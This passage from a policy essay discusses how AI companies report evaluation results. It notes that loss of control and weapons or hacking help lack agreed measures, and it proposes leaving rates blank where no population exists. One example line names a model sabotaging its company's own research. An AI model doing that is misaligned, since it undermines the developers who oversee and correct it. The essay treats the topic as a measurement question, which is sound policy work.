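Agreed measures would help, but several important areas lack them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed American framework, says that loss of control and even the ability to help with hacking or weapons "lack agreed evaluation methods". It notes that the framework would apply some of its rules based on "severe risk", a phrase the framework doesn't define. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would develop the missing methods later with the companies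 it is supposed to measure.

So for severe and rare dangers, a company should normally leave the share blank. It can still list known gaps, the model version and the evaluator's name, since none of these depends on a total. Where a real total exists, as with the replayed ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI uses to forecast common failures, the company should give the share and name the population. It could then report a low rate of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations and, on the next line, "sabotage of the company's own research: no share available".
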